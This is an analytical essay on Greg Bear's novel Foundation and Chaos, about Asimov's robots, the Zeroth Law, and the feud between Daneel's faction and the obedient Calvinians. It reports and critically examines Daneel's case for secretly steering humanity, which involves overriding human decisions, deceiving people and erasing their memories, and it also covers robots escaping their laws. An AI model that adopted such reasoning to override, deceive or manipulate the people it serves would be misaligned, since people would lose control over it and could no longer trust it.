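# Greg Bear's Foundation and Chaos and its war between robots over the Zeroth Law

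## What is Foundation and Chaos, and where does its quarrel between robots come from?

*Foundation and Chaos* is a science fiction novel by the American writer Greg Bear, published by HarperPrism in early 1998. It is set in the universe of Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories, which Asimov began in the 1940s and was still adding to in the years before his death in 1992. In Bear's novel, a few robots live in hiding among people who know of robots only through legend. One of them, R. Daneel Olivaw, is about 20,000 years old and has spent most of that time secretly guiding human history, because he believes that a robot's highest duty is to humanity as a whole. Other robots deny that they have any such duty and try to stop him.

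*Foundation and Chaos* is the middle volume of the Second Foundation Trilogy. Bear, Gregory Benford and David Brin signed with HarperCollins and the Asimov estate in 1995 to write one novel each, according to the preface to their panel discussion, *Building on Isaac Asimov's Foundation* (1997). Benford's *Foundation's Fear* came out in 1997 and Brin's *Foundation's Triumph* in 1999. Bear took the job with some reluctance. He writes in *An Extended Vacation on Trantor* that his style was very different from Asimov's, but that the offer had the support of Asimov's widow Janet and his agent Ralph Vicinanza, and he couldn't turn it down. Of Asimov's books, the ones about robots had influenced Bear most. Bear also thought that Asimov had left larger questions about predestination and freedom untouched.

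### The Empire and the mathematician

The *Foundation* stories are about a Galactic Empire of about twenty-five million worlds that is slowly falling apart. On its capital, the metal-covered planet Trantor, the mathematician Hari Seldon has developed psychohistory, a way of predicting what very large populations will do. Asimov modeled it on the physics of gases. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the pressure and temperature of the whole gas follow a simple law, and Seldon assumes that individual choices likewise cancel out across a quadrillion people. (Benford and Bear both told the 1996 panel that a gas is a poor model of a society.) Seldon's equations show that the Empire cannot be saved, so he arranges for a community of scholars, the Foundation, to be exiled to the remote planet Terminus, where it can start to build something more durable. A hidden Second Foundation of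 mentalics, people who can sense and alter the thoughts of others, is to correct the plan when events stray from it.

None of this needed robots, which Asimov at first wrote about in a separate series. He joined the two series in the 1980s. Brin's explanation is that Asimov kept finding fault with his own solutions. A theory of averages could not account for a freak individual, so Asimov added the Second Foundation. But a secret elite with mental powers looked like a permanent aristocracy, so he put robots behind it, because they would not found dynasties. Käkelä (2017), in *Lectio praecursoria*, a talk introducing a doctoral thesis on Asimov, finds the same pattern across the fiction, with the elites who run things turning out to be controlled by elites who are better hidden. By the end of the series, Daneel is the hidden controller behind all the others.

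### Three laws, and one above them

Robots could play that part only because of a change to the rules that Asimov had given them. His robots have "positronic" brains, and their makers build three laws into every one. Asimov first stated all three together in the story "Runaround" in March 1942, and credited his editor, John W. Campbell, with having formulated them in a conversation in December 1940. In substance, following the text in SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics*, they are:

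1. A robot may not injure a human being, or stand by while one comes to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless doing so would break the First or Second Law.

The ranking determines which law a robot follows when the laws conflict. A robot will refuse an order to hit a bystander, but it will generally obey an order to walk into a furnace.

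In the stories, though, the laws act more like forces in a robot's brain than like clauses in a statute, and their strength varies. The robot in "Runaround" has an unusually strong Third Law because it was expensive to make. When a weakly worded order would take it into danger, the two pressures balance, and it circles the hazard at a fixed distance. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993), an analysis written for computing professionals, collects many such cases. In the later novels, Asimov used the term "roblock" for the condition in which a robot freezes between demands of equal strength.

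All three laws are about individual people. Read strictly, they require a robot to protect one person even if the survival of everyone else is at stake. Asimov had begun to work on this problem by 1950, in "The Evitable Conflict", where machines that manage the Earth's economy do slight harm to a few people for the good of all. He turned the idea into a rule, the Zeroth Law, in the 1985 novel *Robots and Empire*. It forbids a robot to harm humanity, or to let humanity come to harm by doing nothing. It outranks the other three laws, so a robot may injure or disobey a person if the alternative is harm to humanity.

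### How Giskard and Daneel reached the Zeroth Law

*Robots and Empire* takes place thousands of years before Seldon, when humans have split into two camps. The Spacers live on fifty comfortable planets with robots to serve them. The Settlers come from crowded Earth and have started to colonise their own worlds. A Spacer woman named Gladia owns two robots, Daneel and Giskard. Daneel looks human and once worked with Elijah Baley, an Earth detective who has been dead for nearly two centuries. Giskard looks more primitive, and only Daneel knows that he can read and adjust minds.

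The robots discover that two Spacer roboticists, Kelden Amadiro and Levular Mandamus, intend to destroy the population of Earth with a device that speeds up the natural radioactive decay in the planet's crust. The robots want to stop the plan, but the First Law forbids them to harm humans, so they cannot attack Amadiro directly.

The robots find a way round it in stages. Baley, when dying, had told Daneel to think of a single life as one thread in a tapestry and to keep his mind on the tapestry. Fandomania's *The Fourth Robot Novel* traces Daneel's idea of a higher law to that memory. Then the robots notice that roboticists can in effect rewrite the laws, since a robot protects only what its makers have defined as human. One robot starts to suggest that robots might be able to modify the laws too, but the thought causes so much internal conflict that the robot cannot finish the sentence.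 Daneel states the new law outright only when the danger to Earth has become clear and urgent.

Asimov put objections to the Zeroth Law into the same book. A human roboticist points out that one can see an injury to a person, whereas humanity is an abstraction that nobody can point to. The robots reply that Giskard, who is telepathic, can detect the combined hum of all the minds on Earth, and that one can imagine a similar hum for the whole Galaxy, so humanity is something one can point to. Clarke suspects that robots who learn to reason about abstractions will become adept at sophistry, and the reply does seem to miss the point. A hum might establish that humanity exists, but a robot could not learn from it what is good for humanity. One of the robots raises a deeper worry, that the First Law deals with individuals and certainties while the Zeroth Law deals with vague groups and probabilities.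 The two robots adopt the Zeroth Law anyway. They also conclude that choosing between groups of humans will not be enough and that "we must be able to shape", which is roughly what Daneel does for the next 20,000 years.

The climax comes at Three Mile Island, the site of the Pennsylvania nuclear plant. Amadiro wants Earth dead within years. Giskard, acting under the Zeroth Law, alters Amadiro's mind and damages his own brain in doing so. Mandamus then says he had always meant the poisoning to take many decades. Stoskopf (2019), in *The Robots of Dawn and Robots and Empire by Isaac Asimov*, summarises his two reasons. A slow disaster would force the people of Earth to leave and settle other worlds. It would also end Earth's almost mystical hold on the Settlers, which keeps them from pushing farther into space.

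Giskard is persuaded. He lets Mandamus start the process, then removes Mandamus's memory of having done it. He expects the emigrants to bring new vigour to the species, fill the Galaxy and eventually unite in a single empire, as they do in Asimov's later history. But he cannot be sure of this, and the uncertainty destroys him. The First Law still operates in his brain, and he has broken it on an enormous scale for a benefit to humanity that he has estimated but cannot confirm. That benefit is not enough to outweigh the harm. As his brain fails, he manages to pass his mental powers to Daneel before he stops permanently.

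Asimov had a practical reason for this plot. Several of his early novels blame a nuclear war for Earth's radioactivity, and he later realised that a war would not make the planet's crust radioactive. The site Asimov Reviews ranks *Robots and Empire* low as a novel but calls the Zeroth Law "a brilliant stroke", because it prepared the way for robots to influence events in the *Foundation* books. It also gave those books an awkward backstory, because the first great act under the new law was to let humanity's home world slowly become uninhabitable. No human with a stake in the decision had agreed to it, and the one who carried it out could not remember doing so. A robot that accepted Giskard's reasoning could see the act as a painful rescue, while one that recognised only the original Three Laws would see that a robot had allowed harm to a whole planet's people.

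### A schism announced in advance

No group of robots in *Robots and Empire* draws that second conclusion. Brin described such a group on 12 April 1996, at the Eaton Conference on science fiction in Riverside, California, where the three authors discussed their plans. The journal *Science Fiction Studies* printed the edited transcript in March 1997, a year before Bear's novel appeared.

Brin set a rule for the new books that left room for dissent. Writers had to respect events that had unambiguously happened in Asimov's universe, but they did not have to accept everything a character said about them, since characters can be biased or misinformed. They could therefore challenge Daneel's good opinion of his own work.

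Brin described the challenge in religious terms. He called Daneel and his followers "Giskardian" robots and cast them as heretics who had come up with a new testament, the Zeroth Law, and could use it to justify almost anything. This heresy, he said, "just cries out for a counter-reformation". He planned to have it come from robots from the Spacer planet Solaria, who would call themselves Calvinians after Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist in Asimov's early stories. They would believe that there is no Zeroth Law, and that humans should be obeyed and should know the truth about their past. They would be much weaker than Daneel and terrified of him, having been on the run for fifteen thousand years. Brin planned to introduce them in the third volume, at the end of Seldon's life.

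Bear's plans were vaguer and much smaller. He complained that his two friends were elephants who had trampled the field and left him a few blades of grass. He thought he would cover about a week, around the time Seldon announces psychohistory, and write something like a John Grisham thriller set on Trantor, with plenty of political background. He would bring in the huge issues only where they directly affected the human characters. When Brin asked whether he meant the months before Seldon's trial, Bear replied that he hadn't "the foggiest idea", as he was in the middle of another book.

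Bear did write about the trial, but he took on the huge issues as well. The Giskardians and Calvinians both appear by name in his novel, and they take up so much of it that Silver, in a 1998 review of *Foundation and Chaos*, suggested *Foundation and Robots* as a more accurate title. The most likely explanation is that Brin devised the schism for the last volume and Bear, whose book came out earlier, was the first to use it in a novel. Bear said at the panel that he had been reading Brin's outline. The speakers helped edit the transcript, so some of Brin's wording may date from after April 1996, but it was in print well before Bear's novel went on sale.

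### The story

The novel runs alongside the opening of Asimov's first *Foundation* book. In chapter 1, excerpted on the bookseller Powell's site, Seldon is old, grieving and a month away from his trial for treason, whose outcome he believes he already knows. He also knows about Daneel, "the best of friends, the most compelling of taskmasters", but Daneel has made sure that Seldon can never tell another human being. Asimov Reviews' *Foundation and Chaos* gives the fullest summary of what follows. The trial is meant to end in the exile that will create the Foundation, but two other conflicts threaten that plan. The first is at the palace, where Linge Chen holds the real power behind the young Emperor Klayus, and a rival courtier, Farad Sinter, hopes to take Chen's place. Sinter is obsessed with proving the old legends that robots meddle in human affairs. He is helped by a powerful mentalic,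 Vara Liso, a renegade from the group that is to become the Second Foundation. Imperial troops are soon hunting across Trantor for others with such gifts, including Klia Asgar, a young courier from the underworld of the Dahl district, and a stranger in green offers her refuge with people like herself. The second conflict is among the robots. Those who reject Daneel's stewardship have decided to stop Seldon, and an accident in space has apparently removed the Three Laws from the brain of Lodovik Trema, once one of Daneel's most trusted lieutenants.

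## What do the robot factions believe, and how do they fight?

Daneel states his creed in chapter 6 of Bear's novel, the day after learning that Lodovik's ship is missing. As he interprets it, the Zeroth Law allows a robot to harm some humans if doing so prevents harm to the majority. He recognises that this means the end justifies the means, and that people have caused a great deal of suffering on that principle, but he sets the matter aside because he has work to do.

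Asimov worded the Zeroth Law in terms of humanity. Bear adds majorities in an essay on his website, where the law lets a robot harm a human for the good of "a greater number of humans, or humanity as a whole". The majority version is easier to apply because a robot can at least try to count people. But the robot still has to forecast harms before it can compare them, which is why Daneel needs psychohistory so badly.

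He also still thinks in terms of the First Law. More than thirty-eight billion people live on Trantor alone, and he cannot stand by while the Empire collapses around them. The Zeroth Law plays a smaller role, allowing him to keep functioning when his interventions lead to pain and death.

### Daneel's methods

Tens of thousands of robots live in disguise across the Galaxy. Daneel prefers to put his agents in modest posts, where a small change may set off larger ones, but some reach high positions. Lodovik worked for Daneel throughout his twenty-five years at Linge Chen's side, and helped him design the commission through which Chen now rules. Chen was sure that Lodovik would never betray him and invited him to family occasions, where Lodovik played solemnly with the children. In chapter 19, believing Lodovik dead, Chen cuts himself twice beside the ear as a mourning rite.

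Humans are not allowed to know any of this. Chen has sent a pilot called Mors Planch to look for the missing ship. Daneel secretly pays Planch to bring Lodovik to him and tell Chen that Lodovik is dead. When Planch hands Lodovik over in chapter 22 and asks Daneel who he is, Daneel apologizes and says Planch will soon forget what he has seen. On the ride back to the spaceport, Planch cannot work out why he went to the countryside, but he has a recorder in his pocket with five hours of recording on it.

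Daneel's interference with Seldon's mind is more lasting. In the opening chapter, which Powell's excerpts, Seldon imagines a reunion at which he would "vent some of his anger at the restrictions and demands" that Daneel has placed on him. Only later does he learn how far the restrictions go. In chapter 15 he recovers the memory of a prisoner who once offered to tell him about machines that look human, and he wonders what Daneel has done to him. In chapter 20 he struggles to say the word "robot" to the Emperor, because the block that protects Daneel's identity has spread to other parts of his memory. Daneel relies on Seldon's forecasts, but Seldon reflects that Daneel's prohibitions have kept him from ever analysing the robot legends, even though those legends have set off massacres.

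### The Calvinians in the warehouse

The first account of the Calvinians comes from Daneel, who is not neutral. In chapter 22, he tells Lodovik that the robots split many times after humans abandoned them, and that the Calvinians were the ones who held strictly to the Three Laws. He adds that before those splits, humans had made robots do degrading tasks, which he does not specify, and that the future Calvinians had carried them out. He has heard nothing of the Calvinians for centuries and thinks they may all be inactive.

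The Calvinians have a base in a warehouse district near Streeling, the part of Trantor where Seldon works and Daneel has his balcony. Their leader is R. Plussix, according to Fandom's *R. Plussix*. They believe that a robot must protect and obey individual people, and that decisions about humanity's future belong to humans because no law gives them to robots.

In Chapter 4, for example, the stranger in green, whose name turns out to be Kallusin, arranges to meet the courier Klia Asgar. When she gets up to leave, he takes hold of her arm. She tells him to let go, and his hand springs back as if stung. He needs several seconds to compose himself. Klia realises that he obeyed her as though she owned him, without her using her mentalic power. His mind has a clean, slightly metallic taste to her, and it occurs to her that he doesn't need to breathe. Bear never explains the moment, but a reader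 who knows the Second Law can see that Kallusin is a robot obeying a human's order.

Kallusin then truthfully tells Klia that someone at the palace is hunting people like her and believes they are robots. He adds that Seldon's granddaughter Wanda is also gathering people with Klia's gift, and that Klia may go to her if she prefers. He leaves a card and walks away. He pretends to be blind and does not mention that he is a robot. Klia goes to the address on the card in chapter 24, after the hunt has left her without work or contacts. Her choice is not very free, but the palace, not Kallusin, has limited it. Kallusin gave her a warning and an alternative, which is more than Daneel gave Planch.

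In his review, Silver finds it hard to see Daneel's opponents as anything but subversive, because readers have known Daneel through so many of Asimov's books. He thinks Bear tries to correct for this by keeping Daneel offstage for most of the novel. In the first two dozen chapters, Daneel is offstage only in the sense that he has few scenes. He appears at length in just two chapters, but his orders and the gaps he has left in people's memories turn up in many others, and these make his opponents look reasonable more than his absence does. He also lives among the poor disguised as a filthy beggar and taps illegally into Trantor's networks, so he looks more like a subversive than anyone else in these chapters. Silver is more convincing when he suggests that readers start out sympathetic to Daneel. Bear lets us into Daneel's thoughts in chapter 6, whereas we see Kallusin only from outside and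 first hear the Calvinians' beliefs from their enemy.

### How Lodovik loses the laws

At the start of the novel, Lodovik is travelling to Sarossa, a planet in the path of a supernova's shock front. His ship is to evacuate only some imperial records and a list of favoured families. Its last jump through hyperspace goes wrong and drops it into the shock front. Neutrinos normally pass through matter without affecting it, but here they are so dense that they turn neutrons into protons in a few thousandths of a percent of the atoms on board. That is enough to fatally poison all two hundred people aboard. Lodovik tells the captain that he is a robot, that his programming obliges him to protect the crew, and that he can do nothing for them.

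In chapter 5 the deaths slow Lodovik down, affecting his brain like a drain of energy, although he neither caused them nor could have prevented them. At this stage he still reacts to human deaths much as a robot should. Alone on the bridge with no duty to perform, he starts to reflect on himself and dislikes it. He also starts to hear a voice that calls itself something like "Voldarr" and tells other bodiless minds that he is one of their hated persecutors.

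This is a computer simulation of the French philosopher Voltaire, which Benford introduced in the first volume of the trilogy. Daneel has told his robots a little about such beings, which once occupied Trantor's data networks and took revenge on some of his robots before leaving the planet. In chapter 14, Lodovik feels sure that someone or something has been examining him and meddling with his programs.

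The test comes after Planch has found Lodovik and hidden him in a box. Two crew members of Planch's hired ship, bribed to look for a mechanical man, open the box and prepare to cut into his scalp. Lodovik works out his options, sits up and takes hold of one man's wrist, and the man has a heart attack. Lodovik helps him as far as he can. In chapter 18 he goes over what happened and notices that he isn't reacting as a robot that had hurt someone should, by thinking more slowly, criticising itself and perhaps shutting down. He regrets the injury, but he is calm and in full working order.

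Lodovik and most summaries of the novel blame the neutrinos, though the order of events allows for a second cause. The burst had already passed through him when the crew's deaths slowed him down, and he noticed the missing reaction only after the voice had visited him. The neutrino damage may have taken time to show. But if Voltaire helped cause the change, someone else was steering Lodovik's thoughts when he seemed to become free. Voltaire appears to mean well. Asimov Reviews quotes a speech from the novel that sounds like his, in which the speaker tells another artificial being of his concern for the humans who made them both and adds, "However wrongly, I regard myself as human."

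### His argument with Daneel, and his choice

Daneel and Lodovik meet on Madder Loss, a planet that was a centre of art and science until Trantor cut off its resources. They greet each other in a burst of microwaves, then talk at human speed, in human words, by agreement. Lodovik reports that he no longer has to obey the Three Laws, but Daneel can see nothing wrong in Lodovik's diagnostics. Lodovik asks Daneel to destroy him or take him to Eos, the only world where robots can still be repaired. He warns that he might disobey orders and may be dangerous.

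Then Lodovik tells Daneel that the Plan is a mistake, and cites Madder Loss, the world outside the window, as evidence. Officials on Trantor ruined it, but Daneel was behind the policy, because he expected such worlds to fight one another to replace the Empire. Planch had loved the planet, and Lodovik has come to respect his judgement. Lodovik also suggests that the Zeroth Law may be a mutation that has spread among robots like a virus, perhaps as a result of an earlier mutation that gave robots their mental powers.

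Daneel replies that if this were true, everything he has tried to do would be wrong, and he and all his followers ought to be shut down. He explains what is at stake but gives Lodovik no reason to think the law is valid. Daneel then mentions the Calvinians, whom Lodovik has never heard of despite thousands of years in Daneel's service. Daneel evidently limits what both robots and humans may know.

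The publisher's blurb on Greg Bear's website gives a different account: "To ensure his loyalty, Daneel has Lodovic secretly reprogrammed." This does not fit well with Chapter 22, where Lodovik himself proposes the repair, Daneel agrees to it openly, and both say they hope he will recover. The repair would be secret from humans, but so is everything else about him. The visit to Eos also does not seem to make the laws binding on him again. According to Silver, Lodovik has "chosen to embrace those laws on his own", and Kirkus Reviews describes him in the sequel as still unconstrained by them.

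Lodovik ends up acting much like the Calvinians, but for very different reasons. Kallusin's hand opens before he can think about it, whereas Lodovik serves people because he has decided to. He could therefore stop, and he has to judge for himself what serving them requires. He is less inclined to change what humans are allowed to know. He told the ship's captain the truth while the laws still governed him, but after losing them he assures Planch that his survival has nothing to do with robots.

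Silver also complains that Bear never fully examines what a robot without laws would be, and makes no use of an earlier trilogy on the subject by Roger MacBride Allen, which Asimov had approved. The scenes aboard the ship and on Madder Loss do show exactly which reaction Lodovik has lost, and that he is still honest with Daneel and concerned for strangers. But Lodovik is an easy case, because he keeps the habits of thousands of years of service after the compulsion goes. In these chapters he wants nothing for himself except to be useful and to be well again. Allen's robot Caliban, by contrast, wakes with no laws and has to learn about people from nothing. Silver's criticism largely stands, because Bear shows that a robot might go on serving after losing its laws, but shows very little about what one would do if it had never been made to serve.

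### The plan against Seldon's mind

The Calvinians gather mentalics to use against Daneel and to remove psychohistory from Seldon's mind. Without Seldon's equations, Daneel would lack his best tool for managing the fall of the Empire. But the plan is hard to defend on Calvinian principles.

Whether the First Law lets a robot change someone's mind depends on whether the change counts as an injury. Asimov treated mental pain as harm as early as 1941, in the story "Liar!", where a mind-reading robot tells people comforting falsehoods because the truth would hurt them. Seldon has given most of his life to psychohistory. By the opening of the novel he has also lost his wife and son, and the Plan is nearly all he has left to look forward to. A Calvinian might argue that removing it from his mind would cause no pain because he would not remember what he had lost, but by that reasoning very little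 done to a mind would count as harm. Nor can the Calvinians say that they would only be undoing Daneel's interference. Daneel put the blocks on Seldon's memory, but Seldon had worked out the basic idea of psychohistory before they met.

The robots can't avoid this problem by using human mentalics. Klia breaks no law if she alters Seldon, because the laws bind only robots. But a robot that knows what she is going to do must prevent the harm, and these robots would have recruited her to cause it. Asimov considered a similar trick in *The Naked Sun*, where a murderer gives robots separate tasks that look innocent so that no robot knows it is helping to kill, but the Calvinians would know the whole plan.

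The Second Law does not help them either. Seldon has not asked anyone to take psychohistory away, and he would surely tell them to stop if he knew. They could avoid disobeying him by acting before he finds out, but that would follow the law's wording while defeating its purpose, which is that humans give the orders.

That leaves the First Law's ban on harm through inaction. The Calvinians could argue that psychohistory will allow hidden rulers to manage trillions of lives, and that a robot must not let this happen. But they would then be weighing an injury to one man against a predicted benefit to very many people, which is the kind of reasoning they condemn in Daneel.

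The Zeroth Law allows a robot to alter Seldon's mind if doing so will benefit humanity. Daneel believes that humanity needs psychohistory, so he protects Seldon's knowledge of it and blocks only his knowledge of robots. If he stopped believing this, the same law would allow him to erase the equations himself. The Calvinians' plan therefore fits Daneel's law better than it fits their own.

If Seldon's equations are right, the Calvinians would be choosing humanity's future by destroying his Plan. Asimov's Seldon expects thirty thousand years of barbarism if nobody acts, but only a thousand if the Plan works. The Calvinians would make that choice for everyone, in secret. They could say that they only want to end Daneel's control and have no particular future in mind. They would be partly right, since people without a Plan would at least make their own mistakes. But a more faithful Calvinian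 would go to Seldon, tell him what Daneel has done to his memory and ask for instructions. Kallusin comes closer to this with Klia than his faction does with Seldon.

### Why the laws cannot decide it

Both factions accept the Three Laws, but they disagree about whether a higher law, the Zeroth Law, requires robots to protect humanity as a whole. The Three Laws don't address that question. When a Calvinian accuses Daneel of breaking the First Law, he doesn't deny it, but answers that the higher law allowed it. Daneel can accuse the Calvinians of neglecting humanity, and they will reply that nobody ever made them responsible for it.

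Lodovik tries to break the deadlock with his virus theory, which questions where the Zeroth Law came from. If robots caught it from one another, their agreement is poor evidence that it is true. But the same objection applies to the Three Laws, since engineers built those into robots and no robot reasoned its way to them. Daneel can also argue that Lodovik's doubts are a fault, because they began only after an accident damaged his brain.

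The factions might ask a human to decide. The Second Law would oblige the Calvinians to take the answer seriously, but the Zeroth Law would let Daneel overrule it if it seemed likely to harm humanity. Hardly any human knows the question exists, however, and humans have all forgotten Susan Calvin, whom every robot remembers.

The two factions fight through deception and force. None of the Three Laws forbids a robot to destroy another robot, but the need to stay hidden restrains both sides, so they work through people. Daneel hires Planch and sends Seldon to the palace with a warning so faint that Seldon thinks he may have dreamed it. The Calvinians recruit mentalics, whose power over minds gives them a chance against Daneel, who has the same power.

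The plan against Seldon's mind fails, as it must for the book to fit Asimov's original stories. In those, Seldon keeps his psychohistory after the trial, finishes his Plan and records messages for the Foundation to hear after his death, and Daneel is still at work some five centuries later. The robots' quarrel continues in Brin's sequel. According to Kirkus Reviews, robots in that book inspire a plot to kidnap the dying Seldon, make him young again for a while and send him five hundred years into the future, this time to protect his Plan.

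## How does Daneel justify steering humanity in secret, and what speaks against it?

In chapter 87, Daneel visits Lodovik in a prison cell on Trantor after Imperial forces have raided the Calvinians' warehouse and locked up 31 robots and 44 humans. Lodovik accuses Daneel of conspiring with Giskard to let Earth die, without once asking a human being whether they were right. He says the servants became the masters. Daneel answers that he has no doubt he and Giskard did what was right and necessary.

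His reasons, there and elsewhere in the novel, add up to an argument like this:

1. Humanity as a whole can come to harm, over and above the harm that comes to particular people.
2. Left to itself, humanity is likely to do itself such harm, and a robot with the right tools can see it coming.
3. If people knew that robots were guiding them, the guidance would fail or make things worse.
4. A robot must not let humanity come to harm by doing nothing.
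5. So robots must guide humanity in secret.

The Calvinians reject the fourth step, the Zeroth Law. But a robot could accept that law and still think Daneel was wrong, because his justification also depends on claims about people and about what he can predict. The novel supports some of these claims much better than others.

### How dangerous are people?

Daneel argues that humans need guidance because, without it, they committed genocide against one another and ordered robots to commit what he calls the greatest crimes in the history of the Galaxy. He still finds the details unpleasant to discuss. He blames biology, saying that humans inherited fear and hatred from distant ancestors who hid in the dark from scaly monsters. He says humans have had the power to destroy both themselves and the Galaxy for many thousands of years.

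Most of this rests on Daneel's word, though Lodovik, who disputes much of what else he says, doesn't challenge it. The crimes are also a problem for the Calvinians, because the robots who committed them were following orders. An obedient robot may therefore be more dangerous than one that sometimes refuses. *Forward and Backward with the Foundation*, a critic's essay on the later *Foundation* books, mentions that Brin's volume includes the extermination of alien species and attributes it to robots outside Daneel's faction. If aliens were among the victims Daneel has in mind, he seems to care about them even though the Zeroth Law, which protects only humanity, gives him no reason to.

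Daneel's history doesn't show that people are still violent. The Empire's long peace could have come about because he restrained a violent species or because the species calmed down by itself, and he has left no unguided population to compare it with.

### Measuring harm to humanity

Psychohistory is a better answer to the complaint that humanity is an abstraction than the hum of minds is, because it gives a robot a way to compare the results of acting and not acting. Daneel tells Lodovik that he came to Trantor to improve the human tools of prediction.

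But even a perfect forecast wouldn't determine what counts as harm. In Powell's excerpt, Seldon reflects that an empire, "unlike a corpse, continues to feel pain after death", and pictures "a million billion faces" blurring together to fill the area under the curve of the Empire's decline. He can calculate that area, but he admits that the equations insulate him from the individual lives inside it. Somebody still has to decide how much freedom a longer peace is worth. Brin gave the 1996 panel an example of how far two judgements of the same events can differ. Seldon sees rebellion and social ferment on countless worlds as a catastrophe, while Benford's volume depicts planet after planet having a renaissance.

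In Bear's novel, too, the equations of psychohistory are imperfect, as Daneel himself admits. He tells Lodovik that human history is chaotic, and that where people can predict it, the prediction changes what happens. The most important events, he says, such as the birth of an extraordinarily powerful mentalic, are unpredictable by nature and tend to work against psychohistory. He still expects the First Foundation to succeed, but partly because psychohistory will give its members something to believe in. *Forward and Backward with the Foundation* raises the question, about one of Asimov's own prequels, of when exactly psychohistory turned from an unproved speculation into something that could support strong moral claims. Daneel's admission makes that question harder for him to answer.

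In the same conversation, Daneel applies a much stricter standard of proof. He had once thought he would have to destroy Lodovik, but he now classifies him as human because Lodovik has free will, looks human and has outgrown his programming. The First Law therefore protects Lodovik, and Daneel cannot use the Zeroth Law to override it without compelling evidence that humanity would benefit. He has no such evidence, and the opposite might be true. The rule is sensible, but it is hard to see how it would have allowed Daneel to ruin Madder Loss, or Giskard, with his doubts, to let Earth become radioactive.

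### Why keep it secret?

Daneel never really answers the charge that he failed to consult anyone. He says only that it would be difficult to convey what the human situation was like so many millennia ago. The novel contains better arguments for secrecy. People who know a forecast may act differently because of it and so make it fail. The massacres and Sinter's hunt also show how people react to mere legends about robots.

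Several people learn the truth by the end, and nothing terrible follows. Linge Chen listens to the conversation in the cell from his office. He feels envy and anger, then unexpected sadness, and he lets the robots go as long as they leave Trantor and stop meddling with the Empire. But his reaction may not have been his own, because Daneel uses his mental powers during the conversation, and Chen and the other eavesdroppers lose two minutes of it. The pilot Mors Planch is a clearer case. In chapter 85 he asks Daneel whether he will be free to tell people what happened on Trantor, and Daneel says he may. A handful of people coping with the secret doesn't prove that a quadrillion would. Still, Daneel's willingness to let Planch talk suggests he doesn't think openness is always disastrous, unless he expects nobody to believe Planch.

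Donald Kingsbury's *Psychohistorical Crisis*, an unauthorised novel that *Forward and Backward with the Foundation* discusses at length, addresses the argument from forecasting. Its rulers keep psychohistory secret because the theory doesn't work in a universe where people know it. The hero invents mathematics that overcomes this limitation, and half a century later high schools are teaching it. If that were possible in Daneel's universe, secrecy would be needed only because the theory was incomplete, and the people who benefited from the secrecy would have little reason to complete it.

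Bear also inherited the secrecy from Asimov. Käkelä, who writes about Asimov's fiction, not Bear's, uses "guardianship" for the constant management of humankind by enlightened heroes or other powers. Käkelä finds that Asimov often acknowledges in his stories that people resent such management because it limits their freedom. But Asimov seldom calls for democracy in them, and tends to conclude that the guardians should stay hidden.

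*Managing and Manipulating History*, an earlier article by Käkelä, examines how the first *Foundation* stories make secret guidance seem acceptable. There is always a crisis, so there is never time for slower and more democratic solutions. The stories also include little discussion of whether the guardians are good, because the guardians' reliance on science and reason seems to guarantee it. Daneel's last argument to Lodovik follows the same pattern. He argues that if Seldon doesn't finish his work, the disasters may begin again, and that this cannot be permitted. But the emergency has lasted 20,000 years, which makes it hard to claim that there was no time for slower solutions. Bear does raise the question Käkelä finds missing from Asimov, since Lodovik and Planch both challenge Daneel to his face.

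### What the guidance costs

Daneel admits that his success has left people less free in how they develop. He tells Lodovik that psychohistory is meant to restrain human growth and variation until the species reaches its long-delayed maturity.

Brin gave the panel a more concrete picture of how robots might keep an empire stable for fifteen thousand years. Ordinary citizens and gentry would compete for status in the old ways, while an honest, unimaginative civil service did the real work. Talented people would compete over ideas and be encouraged not to have children. Society would reward artists and eccentrics for revealing themselves, then isolate them and make sure they didn't breed. Benford said that all of this was in the first hundred pages of his volume. If Daneel runs the Empire this way, he is breeding talent and eccentricity out of the population.

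Some accounts of the trilogy add a disease called brain fever. According to TV Tropes, in Benford's volume it leaves people open to Daneel's mental powers, and Seldon was lucky not to catch it as a child. In the publisher's description of Bear's volume on Walmart's site, it is instead the source of Klia Asgar's gift. In chapter 87, Bear's Daneel attributes the restraint on humanity to psychohistory and the rise of strong mentalics to evolution, and he mentions no disease. The publisher's description also gets Lodovik's repair wrong, so it would be unwise to rest any part of the case against Daneel on brain fever.

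Daneel's effect on individuals is much clearer. Because of the ban on telling anyone about Daneel, Seldon has had to mourn his wife, Dors Venabili, without being able to say that she was a robot Daneel had assigned to him. In chapter 90 Daneel brings her back to see him. Seldon weeps, but he assumes he will forget the visit as soon as it is over. He jabs a finger into Daneel's chest and tells the robot to make him forget and leave him in peace. Dors, who is programmed to prevent Seldon's suffering above all else, looks at Daneel with open resentment.

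Daneel treats Planch little better. He wanted Planch to make the recording on Madder Loss, though it had looked like something Daneel had missed. He also made sure that Sinter found out about Planch's dealings with Lodovik. When Planch accuses him of this, Daneel agrees and says that Planch's feelings made him useful. Planch eventually shouts that he would like Daneel to stop anticipating his decisions.

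Bear shows a different way of treating people in chapter 86. Seldon's granddaughter Wanda, a mentalic herself, finds him so depressed that she is tempted to adjust his mind slightly. She decides that it wouldn't be right, because he is entitled to despair if he can give his reasons. Daneel is also fond of Seldon, but has erased his memories several times.

### Vara Liso and the immune response

By this point Lodovik has killed Vara Liso, the mentalic who hunted her own kind for Sinter. She had released a storm of mental force that left the robots around her almost helpless. In his cell, Lodovik can't convince himself that it would have been better to let her live. He also notices that she had not aimed at him, and wonders whether she used him to end her own misery.

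Daneel says that mentalics have appeared in very small numbers for thousands of years, but evolution used to eliminate them because their power of persuasion broke up societies and led to tyranny. He regards ordinary charisma as a weak form of the same gift. In recent centuries evolution has begun to favour mentalics, and Daneel thinks this is obviously humanity's way of rejecting the robots, as a body rejects something foreign. He sees people like Vara Liso as dangerous side effects, and believes humanity is apparently willing to risk the worst tyrant in history to be free of him.

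Daneel's theory is weak as biology. Evolution has no aims, and a trait spreads only if the people who carry it leave more descendants. Daneel would need to explain how the ability to resist a hidden robot, whom almost nobody meets, helps anyone raise children, and he concedes that he doesn't know how the process works. A few centuries also gives a trait few generations to spread. Vara Liso makes a poor antibody, since she spent her time hunting other humans. In the epilogue Voltaire says that at heart she despised all minds that were not human, which fits Daneel's theory better, but he had barely survived her and his judgment may be unreliable.

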